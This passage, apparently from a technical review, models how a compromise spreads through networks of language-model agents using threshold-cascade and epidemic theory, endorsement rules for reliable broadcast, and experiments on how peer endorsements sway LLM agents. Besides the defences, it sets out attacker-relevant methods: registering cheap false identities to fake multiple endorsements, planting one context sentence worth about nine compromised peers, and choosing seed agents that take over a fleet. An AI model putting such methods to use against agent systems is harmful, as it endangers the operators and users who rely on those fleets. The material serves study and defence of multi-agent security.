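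The upper limit in the table is not strict. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports global cascades from single seeds in simulated networks where Watts's condition rules them out. A seed converts a small cluster of vulnerable agents, two of them share a more resistant peer, and their joint endorsement converts it. If that peer is linked to another vulnerable cluster, the cascade can spread there too. Watts's condition misses these cases because it assumes that no agent has two accepting peers early in the cascade, which is true only of very large networks.

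A slightly larger seed has a similar effect. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, worked out the average cascade for a seed that makes up a share $\rho_0$ of the network. Let q be the probability that a link leads to an accepting agent. It must satisfy

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\,G(q),$$

where G(q) is the probability that an honest agent at the end of a link accepts when each of its other peers has accepted with probability q. For small q, G(q) is about $C_1q + C_2q^2$. Here $C_1$ is the left side of Watts's condition, and $C_2$ mainly reflects agents that need two endorsements. If $C_1$ is above 1, any seed can grow. If it is below 1, a cascade still occurs once the seed is large enough. *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* (2024) writes out the improved condition, which for small seeds comes to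 roughly

$$\rho_0 > \frac{(1-C_1)^2}{4C_2}.$$

When no agent yields to a single endorsement, $C_1$ is zero. For k = 2 in a random network, the result then reduces to the critical seed size of $1/(2np^2)$ found by Janson and colleagues. The two theories therefore describe the same bottleneck, which vulnerable agents make easier to pass.

With φ = 0.18 and a mean degree of 6.5, just outside the range in the table, the formula gives about 13 seeds in 10,000 agents. At a mean degree of 8, it gives about 60. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a review, also reports that seeds of only 0.1 per cent shift the limits dramatically. A network that withstands one compromised agent in a test therefore may not withstand a dozen. *Cascading behavior of an extended Watts model on networks* (2021) finds that cascades occur over a wider range when the initial members have more influence over their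 direct neighbours, so the test can also mislead if the compromised agent is unusually persuasive.

### When one endorsement is enough

If every agent accepts on a single endorsement, the fixed-threshold model predicts little beyond one seed converting everyone connected to it. In practice, an agent that reads one bad message might not act on it. Epidemic models account for this with the reproduction number, R, which is the product introduced earlier of the number of agents that read each message (the fan-out) and the probability that a reader accepts it and passes it on (the acceptance probability). As long as nearly everyone else is still honest, one seed leads to $R^g$ new conversions on average at step g. With a fan-out of 10 and an acceptance probability of 0.05, R is 0.5, and an outbreak dies out after involving two agents on average, including the seed. With an acceptance probability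 of 0.15, R is 1.5, and the average number of new conversions grows by half at each step.

An outbreak with R above 1 can still die by chance. Let s be the probability that one seed starts a lasting outbreak. Each of its ten readers accepts and then starts a lasting branch with probability 0.15s, and the outbreak fails only if none of the ten does. Hence

$$1 - s = (1 - 0.15\,s)^{10},$$

which gives s ≈ 0.63. In about 20 per cent of cases the seed convinces nobody at all, and in another 17 per cent the outbreak dies out later. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. Its last column assumes that each compromised agent addresses ten agents chosen at random from a large population.

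| Acceptance probability (fan-out 10) | R | Chance that one seed starts a lasting outbreak | Share of agents a lasting outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0% | – |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0% | – |
| 15% | 1.5 | 63% | 58% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 84% | 80% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 97% | 94% |

More links make this kind of spread easier, but harder under a fractional threshold. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that for similar networks, the limit in both cases is one divided by the mean degree. A disease spreads widely if its transmission rate is above that number, and a threshold cascade is possible only if φ is below it. An operator who adds connections to reduce each peer's influence therefore needs to know which kind of spread the agents are prone to.

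Several recent papers apply the epidemic model to AI agents. In *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) give each compromised peer an independent chance of compromising an agent that trusts it. If each chance is 15 per cent, an agent with three compromised peers is compromised with probability 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. The risk rises smoothly with the number of compromised peers instead of jumping at a threshold. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a reproduction number for false claims that agents adopt from one another. In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes system-wide failure through a trust network, and tests them in simulations.

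A fleet usually contains different kinds of agents, and a separate reproduction number for each kind can be misleading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A compromised networked agent, which can write to shared files and messages, converts on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 tool agents, which are more isolated. A compromised tool agent converts 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other tool agents. Neither kind can sustain an outbreak alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But each converted tool agent, together with the chain of tool agents it starts, converts an average of 0.55/(1 − 0.45) = 1 networked agent. Each networked agent therefore leads to 0.75 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.15 other networked agents, and the outbreak grows. The paper measures the growth per step with the largest eigenvalue of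 the table of conversions, which is 1.092.

The same problem arises with the two routes described at the start, technical connections and persuasion. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model them as two layers of one fleet of financial agents. Dividing the technical network into segments limits an outbreak when only the technical layer matters, but not once persuasion can sustain an outbreak by itself. For instance, if each compromised agent converts 0.8 others through technical connections and 1.2 through persuasion, cutting every technical connection still leaves R at 1.2. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative, so the model shows a gap in a common defence but not how large it is in real fleets.

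R also doesn't show how unevenly agents spread a compromise. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this in populations of language-model agents. Even among agents compromised with about 20 time steps left, 43 per cent converted nobody, and the most active 20 per cent made 62 per cent of the conversions. The three largest spreaders converted 19, 16 and 12 agents directly. A single seed is therefore less likely to start a lasting outbreak than R suggests, because it is likely to be one of the many agents that convert few or none. If R is 1.5 but half of all compromised agents convert nobody (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion of 0.5), the chance of a lasting outbreak drops from 63 to 23 per cent. Outbreaks that survive tend to start with a large spreader and so grow faster.

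Some of the unevenness comes from the trust graph. *Percolation on complex networks* gives the critical transmission probability as ⟨d⟩/(⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩), where d is an agent's number of peers and the angle brackets denote averages over all agents. If every agent has ten peers, this is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If a tenth of the agents have 55 peers and the rest have five, the mean is still ten, but the critical probability falls to about 3 per cent, so an acceptance probability of 5 per cent is enough for an outbreak. The hubs cause this difference, as they did under a fixed threshold.

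Making a random share g of agents immune multiplies R by 1 − g, so if R is 1.5, just over a third of them must be immune to bring it below 1. Far fewer need to be immune if they are the hubs. The review also describes a method that doesn't require a map of the network, which is picking agents at random and protecting a random peer of each. This tends to find hubs because they are peers of so many agents.

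None of these papers gives a value of R that holds for agents in general. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an agent's rate of harmful behaviour in a one-step test does not determine R, because repeated contacts, limited capacity, shared causes of failure and approval rules also affect it. Operators have to estimate R for each deployment.

### When one source counts as several

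A rule of two endorsements is supposed to require two sources, but agents may not be able to tell whether both endorsements come from the same one. In the six-agent network from the start, A alone could not convert anyone when k was 2. Suppose A registers a second identity, and C and D count both. C and D then have two endorsements each, so they accept. E accepts next because C and D, which are real and separate agents, both endorse. B and F each count only one of the converted agents, so they do not accept. With one false identity, the compromise reaches four of the six agents instead of only A.

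A relayed message can do the same without any deception. If D tells C that A has approved the new version, and C mistakes this for D's own approval, C reaches its threshold and accepts. D now has endorsements from both A and C, so it accepts a version it had only mentioned. The empty contact file in the AI Village had much the same effect.

Granovetter studied a related case, in which people give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. For example, someone might be willing to riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined in. If 48 people are rioting, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. But in simulations of the crowd that had stalled at one rioter because nobody had a threshold of 1, friendships rarely produced more than five or ten rioters, so extra weight can get a spread past one gap in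 the thresholds and still leave it stuck at the next.

False identities are often cheap. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 AI agents had registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Anyone can create an agent in these markets, and agents choose whom to pay partly by reputation. The paper cites measurements on three blockchains, where 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated campaigns. That evidence is circumstantial because it rests on reviewers having received their first funds from the same source. The cost figures are more direct. A single top rating lifted the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold, and the median cost of submitting one was 0.3 to 5.5 cents. At these prices, raising k from 2 to 3 costs an attacker at most a few cents more.

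A natural defense is to make trust hard to get even if identities are easy to create. In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others it deals with, and a payment can go through only along a path with enough unused trust. Suppose honest agents have extended 20 units in total to an attacker. The attacker can create thousands of identities that all vouch for one another, but every path from an honest agent to them still crosses the links that carry those 20 units, so honest agents can never have more than 20 units at risk. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. To get more trust, the attacker has to do real business with honest agents or pay for it.

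AgentValve limits payments. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, SumUp, that uses the same idea to limit votes. If the idea were applied to endorsements, C would count at most one endorsement through its link to A, however many identities A creates behind it. The scheme still needs some honest agents to start from, and it does not solve the relay problem, because C's links to A and D are separate and both genuine. To solve that problem, an endorsement has to record who actually checked the version.

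### When honest mistakes supply the rest

Even if every agent counts sources correctly, a second endorsement can come from an honest agent that makes a mistake. Suppose agents examine each new version as well as listening to their peers, and each one wrongly approves a bad version 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An agent has 20 peers, one of which is compromised. With k = 2, it accepts if at least one of the other 19 errs, which has probability

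$$1 - 0.99^{19} \approx 0.17.$$

With k = 3, at least two of the 19 must err, and the probability is about 1.5 per cent. If none of the 20 peers were compromised, the probabilities would be about 1.7 per cent for k = 2 and 0.1 per cent for k = 3. A compromised peer therefore has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold by one. Requiring a third endorsement reduces the risk this much only if the agents err independently, and agents built on the same model may not.

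Suppose a team has 21 agents, one of them compromised, and each agent counts endorsements from all the others. With k = 2, if any of the 20 honest agents wrongly approves a bad version, the rest see two endorsements and accept it. The chance of this is 18 per cent for one bad version and 87 per cent for at least one of ten different versions. With k = 3, two honest agents must wrongly approve the same version, and the chances fall to 1.7 and 16 per cent.

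In a large network, honest agents' mistakes can start a cascade without an attacker. If 1 per cent of 10,000 agents approve wrongly, they act as 100 random seeds. With 20 peers each and k = 2, the critical seed size is about 13, so these mistakes are enough to cause a cascade. To prevent this, honest agents would need an error rate below about 1 in 800. With k = 3, the critical size is about 122, so a 1 per cent error rate falls just short of it.

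Errors can also fill gaps between unequal thresholds. In the ten-agent team where raising one threshold from 1 to 2 stopped the cascade, a wrong approval by any of the nine honest agents restarts it. Both agents with threshold 2 then have enough endorsements, and the cascade reaches the whole team. With a 1 per cent error rate, this happens about 9 per cent of the time. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found more generally that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome of Granovetter's model less sensitive to the exact set of thresholds. A team therefore cannot rely for long on one missing threshold to keep it safe, particularly if its agents reconsider the same version repeatedly, with a new chance to err each time.

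## Theory: choosing how many endorsements to require

The simplest defence against a cascade is to raise the endorsement threshold, k. But agents also depend on one another for correct information, such as a security fix or a warning about a back door. Bootstrap percolation works the same way whether a message is true or false, so every increase in k also makes correct information harder to spread.

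Computer scientists study this trade-off as the problem of reliable broadcast. One honest source must send a message to a whole network in which some members may lie or stay silent, and the honest members know only their own neighbours.

### A rule that keeps false messages out

Koo proposed a rule for this in 2004, for radio networks, and Pelc and Peleg studied it further in 2005. Tseng, Vaidya and Bhandari (2012) state the rule this way in *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults*. Agents with a direct link to the source accept its message at once. Every other agent accepts a message when t + 1 different peers have reported it, and then reports it to its own peers. Here t is the largest number of compromised peers that any honest agent has, rather than a number of rounds as before, so the endorsement threshold is k = t + 1.

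Under this rule, no honest agent accepts a false message. Suppose some did, and let X be the first. The source is honest, so X must have accepted the message because at least t + 1 peers reported it. At most t of them are compromised, so at least one is honest. Honest agents report only what they have already accepted, so that peer accepted the false message before X, which contradicts X being the first.

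The guarantee depends on how many compromised peers each agent has, not on the total number of compromised agents. In the random network of 10,000 agents with 20 peers each, compromising 13 agents at random leaves about three honest agents with two compromised peers. With k = 2, those three accept the false message, and a cascade may follow. The chance that at least one honest agent has three compromised peers is only about 2 per cent, so k = 3 would almost certainly prevent any honest agent from accepting the message.

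The proof also requires that nobody can forge the sender of a message. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2018) point out in *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* that one compromised member could otherwise impersonate any number of others, which has the same effect as false identities. An honest agent that approves a bad version by mistake counts towards t just as a compromised one does.

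### What the rule costs

Blocking false messages is not enough, because the true message has to spread by the same rule and compromised agents can hinder it by staying silent. If they all stay silent, the true message reaches every honest agent only if bootstrap percolation with k = t + 1, starting from the source and its direct peers, reaches everyone in the network that remains without them. Tseng and colleagues proved that the rule works exactly when percolation reaches all the remaining agents for every possible set of compromised agents that gives no honest agent more than t compromised peers.

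In the random network, a source with 20 direct peers effectively starts with 20 seeds. With k = 2 the critical seed size is about 13, so the message usually reaches everyone. With k = 3 the critical size is about 122, so the message will most likely stop at the direct peers. The higher threshold that stops 13 liars from spreading a false message also stops a correction from any single source, and an operator would have to deliver the correction directly to more than a hundred agents for it to spread.

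*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) includes a network of eight agents that is small enough to check by hand. Agents 1 to 5 all link to one another. Agent 6 links to 2, 3 and 4, agent 7 links to 3, 4 and 5, and agent 8 links to 3, 4, 6 and 7. Agent 1 is the source, so 2, 3, 4 and 5 hear from it directly. The table shows the message that agents 6, 7 and 8 accept.

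| Compromised agents | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | true | true |
| 3, which stays silent | true | none |
| 3 and 4, which report the same false message | false | none |

When agent 3 is silent, agent 6 hears the true message from 2 and 4, and agent 7 hears it from 4 and 5. If k = 2, that is enough for both to accept it, and agent 8 then hears it from 4, 6 and 7. If k = 3, agents 6 and 7 are each one report short, so agent 8 hears it only from 4. When 3 and 4 both lie, agents 6, 7 and 8 each receive two false reports and at most one true one, so they accept the false message if k = 2 but not if k = 3.

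Raising k to 3 therefore protects against a second liar, but a single silent agent can then cut off three honest ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the message. An agent that misses a routine update loses little, but one that misses a warning may keep running the version with the back door. An operator could require fewer endorsements to suspend a version than to install one, although a few compromised agents could then suspend good versions.

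Tseng and colleagues also describe a variant in which nobody has to choose k. Agents run the rule for every possible threshold at once and keep the answer from the highest threshold that yields one. If the network can tolerate the actual number of compromised peers, this is safe, because a threshold that is too high yields either the true message or nothing. If it can't, the variant may do worse than a fixed k. For example, when agents 3 and 4 lie, agent 6 gets no answer at k = 3, so it falls back on k = 2 and accepts the false message.

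More links can provide both safety and reach. If an agent has 2t + 1 peers that receive the message before it does, t of them can stay silent and the remaining t + 1, a bare majority, are still enough. Pelc and Peleg proved that the rule succeeds if every agent without a direct link to the source has at least 2t + 1 peers closer to the source than itself. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the rule works for t = 1 in the eight-agent network even though agent 8 has only two such peers.

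*Joining Local Knowledge to Communicate Reliably (Extended Abstract)* (2017) shows that when agents know only their own peers, every safe acceptance rule fails wherever a generalised form of Koo's rule fails to deliver the message. Agents gain from pooling their knowledge of the network only if they start out knowing more than who their own peers are.

### Groups that stop a cascade

Agents 6, 7 and 8 missed the true message because, with agent 3 silent, none of them had three working links to the rest of the network. In general, a blocking group is a set of agents that each have fewer than k peers outside the set. If no member is a seed, no member ever accepts, because the first to accept would need k accepting peers outside the group. Conversely, if a cascade stops early, the agents it has not reached form a blocking group, since any agent with k accepting peers would have accepted. A set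 of seeds therefore takes over the whole network exactly when it includes a member of every blocking group. Choi and McDevitt (2026), in *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds*, prove this for any mixture of thresholds.

The six agents that look after the company's software illustrate the result. With k = 2, B and F are each a blocking group on their own because each has only one peer. The other four agents form a third blocking group, since C's only peer outside the group is B, E's is F, and A and D have none. These three groups do not overlap, so converting everyone takes at least three seeds. Seeding B, F and any third agent is enough to convert the whole team.

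*Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that give their peers unequal weight and can change their minds. Each agent has a private opinion that drifts towards the weighted average of its peers' public actions, and it changes its own action when that opinion crosses a threshold. A "robust action cluster" is a group that keeps a shared action whatever outsiders do, which requires each member to place enough of its weight on the group. Outsiders that place enough weight on the cluster permanently adopt its action, and the enlarged group can then convert more outsiders.

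This cascade reaches everyone exactly when every blocking group, defined by weight instead of by number of peers, contains a seed. The basic model assumes that acceptance is permanent, but here permanence follows from how tightly the group is connected. When agents choose between two actions, such as installing a version or not, the cascade identifies every agent that is certain to adopt, but with more actions it may miss some.

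The agents' exact thresholds matter, as they did for Granovetter's crowds. In one simulation, four seeds won over the other seven agents. When Munif and colleagues gave every agent the average thresholds instead, the seeds won over none. A designer who knows only the average thresholds cannot find the blocking groups.

### Robustness, and links that change

Control engineers use the absence of blocking groups to measure how well a network withstands liars. A network is strongly r-robust with respect to a seed if every group outside the seed contains an agent with at least r peers outside the group, so every blocking group for k = r includes at least one seed agent. A related property, r-robustness, involves no seed. It requires only that at least one of any two non-overlapping groups contain an agent with at least r peers outside its own group.

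The second property is useful when agents have to agree on a number, such as a risk score. In a standard method, each agent discards up to t of the highest peer values above its own and up to t of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. Zhang and Sundaram proved that if the network is (2t + 1)-robust, the honest agents converge on a common value within the range of their starting values. If the network is not even (t + 1)-robust, they may never agree.

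A network can have many links and still not be robust. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two equal halves, in which every agent links to everyone in its own half and to one partner in the other. With 100 agents, an attacker would have to remove 50 to disconnect the network, yet it is only 1-robust. For k = 2, each half is a blocking group. Two compromised agents in the same half convert only that half, but one in each half convert all 100 if they are not partners. Dividing a fleet into teams with few links between them therefore contains an attack only if it starts in one team.

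Links in real networks can also come and go. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs*, use bootstrap percolation to decide which agents can safely take part at each time step. Leaders hold a reference value that followers try to match. The agents first run bootstrap percolation from the leaders with a threshold of 2t + 1, telling one another only whether they are active. A follower that becomes active has at least t + 1 honest active peers, so it joins the averaging. The other followers keep their old values and send nothing.

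If the leaders' value settles, any honest follower that keeps becoming active eventually matches it. Compromised agents can lie about being active, but this changes only which followers take part. In a simulation with three leaders, six followers and one compromised agent, three followers matched the leaders when the compromised agent always claimed to be inactive, and five did when it always claimed to be active. The other honest followers did not, but their values stayed within the range of the honest agents' values.

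Changing links also complicate the spread of a yes-or-no message. Bonomi and colleagues give an example in which every necessary link exists at some point, but one disappears before the agent that would use it has a message to send. In their version of Koo's rule, agents therefore repeat each accepted message at every time step.

### What a designer can compute

A designer who knows the trust graph and every agent's threshold can find the result of any seed, the set of agents compromised at the start, by running the process. With 10,000 agents, the designer can feasibly test every single agent and even all 50 million pairs, since the spread from most pairs stops immediately. But there are about 170 billion triples, and each agent added to the seed multiplies the number of combinations by thousands.

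Two percolation runs from the source help determine whether true messages will get through. According to Bonomi and colleagues, success requires the run with threshold t + 1 to reach everyone, and a run with threshold 2t + 1 that reaches everyone guarantees it. When only the first run succeeds, the designer has to consider every permitted placement of compromised agents. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the eight-agent network, the run with threshold 3 reaches everyone, which guarantees success for t = 1. For t = 2, the run with threshold 5 fails, and the case in which agent 3 is silent shows that true messages don't always get through.

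Building a suitable network is easier than checking an arbitrary one. If the source informs at least 2t + 1 agents directly, and every agent added later has links to at least 2t + 1 earlier ones, the second run will succeed. Zhang and Sundaram use the same kind of construction to build r-robust networks, and Zhang and colleagues show that checking an existing network for r-robustness is intractable in general for any r of 2 or more.

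Finding the smallest contagious set is NP-hard too. *Ore and Chvátal-type Degree Conditions for Bootstrap Percolation from Small Sets* (2016) notes that this holds for k = 2 even if no agent has more than four peers. As mentioned earlier, even a good approximation is hard to find. Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues (2014), in *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations*, show that this remains true when the smallest set has only a few members, the case that most worries a defender. Some special cases are easier. If every agent needs endorsements from more than half of its peers, Feige and Kogan (2019), in *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations*, report that a fast method finds a contagious set larger than the smallest by at most a factor proportional to the largest number of peers any agent has.

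In other networks, a designer can still find lower and upper limits on the size of the smallest contagious set. The number of groups in any collection of non-overlapping blocking groups is a lower limit, because each group must contain a seed. Choi and McDevitt show that the best such limit is exact in networks without loops. For an upper limit, *Influence is a Matter of Degree* (Reichman, 2010) gives a fast procedure. Among the agents that still have at least k peers, it repeatedly deletes the one with the fewest, until every remaining agent has fewer than k. The remaining agents are a contagious set, because the deleted agents accept in reverse order of deletion. If all agents have d peers, this set contains at most a share k/(d + 1) of them. For 10,000 agents with 20 peers each and k = 2, the upper limit is about 950, far more than the 15 or so random seeds that are normally enough if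 the links are random.

Even the exact minimum can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker may not need to convert everyone. In the six-agent team, the smallest contagious set has three members, but A and B alone convert every agent except F. The most damaging seed of a given size is also hard to find. *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (2011) cites a proof by Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos that, with fixed thresholds, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the maximum damage unless P = NP. The same three researchers found that, when thresholds are random, building the seed by repeatedly adding the agent that most increases the expected spread guarantees about 63 per cent of the maximum expected damage.

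## Experiments on how one agent responds to its peers

All of these results take each agent's threshold as known. Unless a written rule sets the threshold, someone has to measure how the language model responds. The result is a response curve, which gives the probability that an agent accepts when m of its d peers have endorsed. For an agent with a fixed threshold k, the curve would be 0 when m < k and 1 when m ≥ k.

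### A threshold that depends on the claim

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured response curves for two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, which have about 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt described the agent's character, stated a forecast for the next day, such as a temperature of 22°C in Boston, and gave the number of the agent's ten peers that had already accepted it. The other peers had expressed no view. The agent then had to reply ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model assigns a score to every possible next word before it produces one, so Banerjee and Moghaddas could calculate the acceptance probability directly instead of sampling many replies. If the scores for the two replies are $\ell_A$ and $\ell_D$, the probability is

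$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_D)}}.$$

The curves were S-shaped. Banerjee and Moghaddas defined the threshold as the number of endorsements at which the probability passes one half, interpolating between whole numbers. The table lists this threshold for two kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | Threshold for Qwen (commute time) | Threshold for Mistral (temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 3.3 of 10 peers (35 minutes) | 2.1 of 10 peers (22°C) |
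| Borderline | 3.6 (3 hours) | 5.2 (35°C) |
| Implausible | 7.1 (6 hours) | 9.9 (45°C) |

The threshold also depended on who endorsed the claim. To accept a plausible temperature, Qwen needed endorsements from three professional meteorologists or from 9.4 people known for spreading rumours. The agent's own character mattered even more. Agents told to be sceptical didn't accept the claim even when all ten peers had, while credulous ones accepted it after a single peer did.

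Background information also shifted the threshold. When the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap, Qwen needed many more endorsements to accept 22°C. With Mistral, changing one sentence about the source's track record moved the threshold by up to 8.9 peers. Writing one sentence into an agent's context may therefore help an attacker as much as compromising about nine of its peers.

The effects of claim, source and character are roughly additive. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three levels of each, and a model that adds three separate effects explained 92 per cent of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80 per cent in Mistral's. They suggest that all three change how well the claim fits with what the agent already believes.

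### How much of the threshold is in the prompt

The standard character in these experiments is a reasonable person called Morgan, and the prompt includes the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", with an exception for clearly false claims. The agents were therefore following an instruction when they waited for several endorsements, and probably also when they gave more weight to trustworthy sources and plausible claims. The prompt doesn't define "enough", so the experiments mainly measure how each model interprets that word. The results are still useful to operators, who write similar prompts for their own agents, but they don't show what an agent would do without the instruction.

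Banerjee and Moghaddas chose forecasts because they were impossible to check, and they caution that the results may not carry over to factual claims. An agent that reviews a software version, by contrast, can read the code and run tests. Both models are also much smaller than those operators would normally trust with such work, and neither could reason before it replied.

Agents seem less likely to adopt their peers' answer when the question has one correct answer and when they reason first. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to it in only 13.3 per cent of cases, and in 6.7 per cent when they reasoned first. By contrast, Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents accepted a plausible forecast when only two or three peers out of ten supported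 it.

Models were more likely to follow peers from their own group, even though group membership was unrelated to reliability. Soffer and colleagues assigned each model to an arbitrary "Group Blue". The models followed the seven wrong peers 16.4 per cent of the time when those peers were also in Group Blue, but only 4.2 per cent of the time when they were in "Group Green". In a trust graph, an agent may therefore give more weight to endorsements from its own team than its operator intended.

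### Thirty agents and a consensus that lasts

Banerjee and Moghaddas then let 30 agents influence one another. In each step, they expressed the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the claim as a number out of ten, put that number in the usual prompt, and let the agent accept with the resulting probability. If three of an agent's six neighbours believed the claim, the agent would read that five of its ten peers had accepted it. These runs therefore test a fractional threshold rather than a fixed k.

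In one experiment, agents had six neighbours on average, and 12 per cent of them believed from the start that it would be 36°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas chose this temperature because it made the outcome uncertain. The belief reached an average of 67 per cent of agents on clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other, and 43 per cent on random networks with the same number of links. The difference was smaller with Mistral, with 83 per cent on clustered networks and 65 per cent on random ones. These results agree with the theory for grids, where overlapping neighbourhoods helped when spreading required two endorsements.

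In a network with hubs, the chance of a takeover dropped sharply as the forecast became less plausible. Near this drop, the same forecast with the same number of seeds sometimes convinced almost everyone and sometimes only a few. Bootstrap percolation has a similar gap between spreads that stall and those that take over.

The simulation also had each undecided agent make a new random choice in each of 15 steps, so an agent with a 10 per cent chance of accepting per step had a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of accepting by the end. Repetition could have the same effect on real agents that reconsider the same request every hour, if their answers vary between attempts.

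To test whether a consensus lasts, Banerjee and Moghaddas let agents change their minds. A second prompt told each believing agent how many of its ten peers still believed the claim, and asked it to reply MAINTAIN or ABANDON. The pressure to believe came from "zealots", agents that never give up the belief. Their share of the network rose in stages from zero to 40 per cent, then fell back to zero. Once every agent believed the claim, they all kept believing it after the last zealot was gone. The gap between the pressure needed to create the consensus and that needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claim.

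In these runs, acceptance was permanent in practice, although agents were free to withdraw it. But at full consensus, each agent reads that all ten of its peers still believe the claim. The experiment shows that a false consensus does not collapse on its own, but it does not show whether a few agents that publicly withdrew could start a cascade of withdrawals.

### When agents already have an answer

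The agents in the first experiment were undecided, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested agents that had to give up an earlier answer to follow their peers. In the prompt, they reminded Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, that it had answered yes or no to a question, and told it what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. The 45 questions were about green energy, responsible AI and mandatory vaccination.

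These response curves were S-shaped too, although the agents had no instruction to follow the majority. On the green energy questions, the share of disagreeing peers that gave an agent an even chance of changing its answer ranged from 62 to 93 per cent, depending on the type of question and the original answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which answered a subset of these questions, the share was typically 40 to 50 per cent. Agents in a team that mixes the two models would therefore have unequal thresholds even with identical prompts.

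The level of disagreement needed to change an agent's answer also depended on the direction of the change. When a question asked about the agent's feelings, 63 per cent disagreement was enough to turn a yes into a no, but turning a no into a yes took 93 per cent. For questions about values, the asymmetry was reversed: turning a yes into a no took 85 per cent, and turning a no into a yes took 63 per cent. If the same is true of software approvals, the number of peers needed to make an agent install a version is a poor guide to the number needed to make it withdraw that version.

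Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also ran networks of 100 agents in which 80 per cent started with the same answer to a question about green energy. When the majority said no, the whole network agreed within about five rounds in every run. When the majority said yes, some networks never agreed, including one in which all the agents were linked to each other. They attribute the difference to a yes being harder to overturn, but their own measurements for this question show the opposite. Agents switched from yes at 55 per cent disagreement, but from no only at 95 per cent.

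Those two thresholds explain the result in the fully linked network. An 80 per cent majority can convert agents that say yes but not agents that say no. At least in this case, measurements on single agents predicted the group's behaviour. The thresholds do not explain why a lattice of local links reached agreement every time from the same starting point.

In these prompts, peers who did not press for a change supported the agent's earlier answer, whereas Banerjee and Moghaddas's other peers were silent. Bootstrap percolation treats the two cases alike because it counts only endorsements. For real agents, opposition may matter. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) found that a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes of answer as a mixed one, although the mixed panel also contained fewer wrong voices. But Soffer and colleagues found that one correct peer from the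 same group as a wrong majority made almost no difference.

### One peer with an explanation

Peers in a team usually give reasons for their verdicts. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest case, with one agent and one peer. They had seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, judge whether a text was positive, whether it was sarcastic, and whether a common-sense statement was true. Both agents first answered alone and explained their answer. If they disagreed, one of them read the other's answer and explanation and decided again. Laustsen and colleagues repeated each round ten times and calculated an influence score, which is 0 if the peer has no effect and 1 if the agent always switches to the peer's answer.

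Most scores were above 0.5, and many were above 0.75, so a single endorsement was often enough in this setting, as in the AI Village. But the agent had only one peer, so the result is equally consistent with a threshold of one endorsement and with a rule that requires all of an agent's peers to endorse. An agent with 20 peers would need one endorsement under the first rule and 20 under the second.

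Scores depended more on the listener than on the speaker, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between listeners and 0.10 between speakers. As a listener, Google's Gemma model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.78 to 0.89 on average across its peers, depending on the task, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.28 on sarcasm. An operator who wants to slow the spread of bad endorsements might therefore gain more by choosing agents that are hard to persuade than by excluding persuasive ones.

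Testing an agent alone does not reveal how easily its peers can sway it. Gemma gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for about 98 per cent of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest model to sway. Size did not reliably predict influence either, since small models often persuaded large ones. By contrast, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's word took over the group in naming games, where agents try to settle on a shared word and no answer is correct. Size may matter more when there is no correct answer to argue for, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

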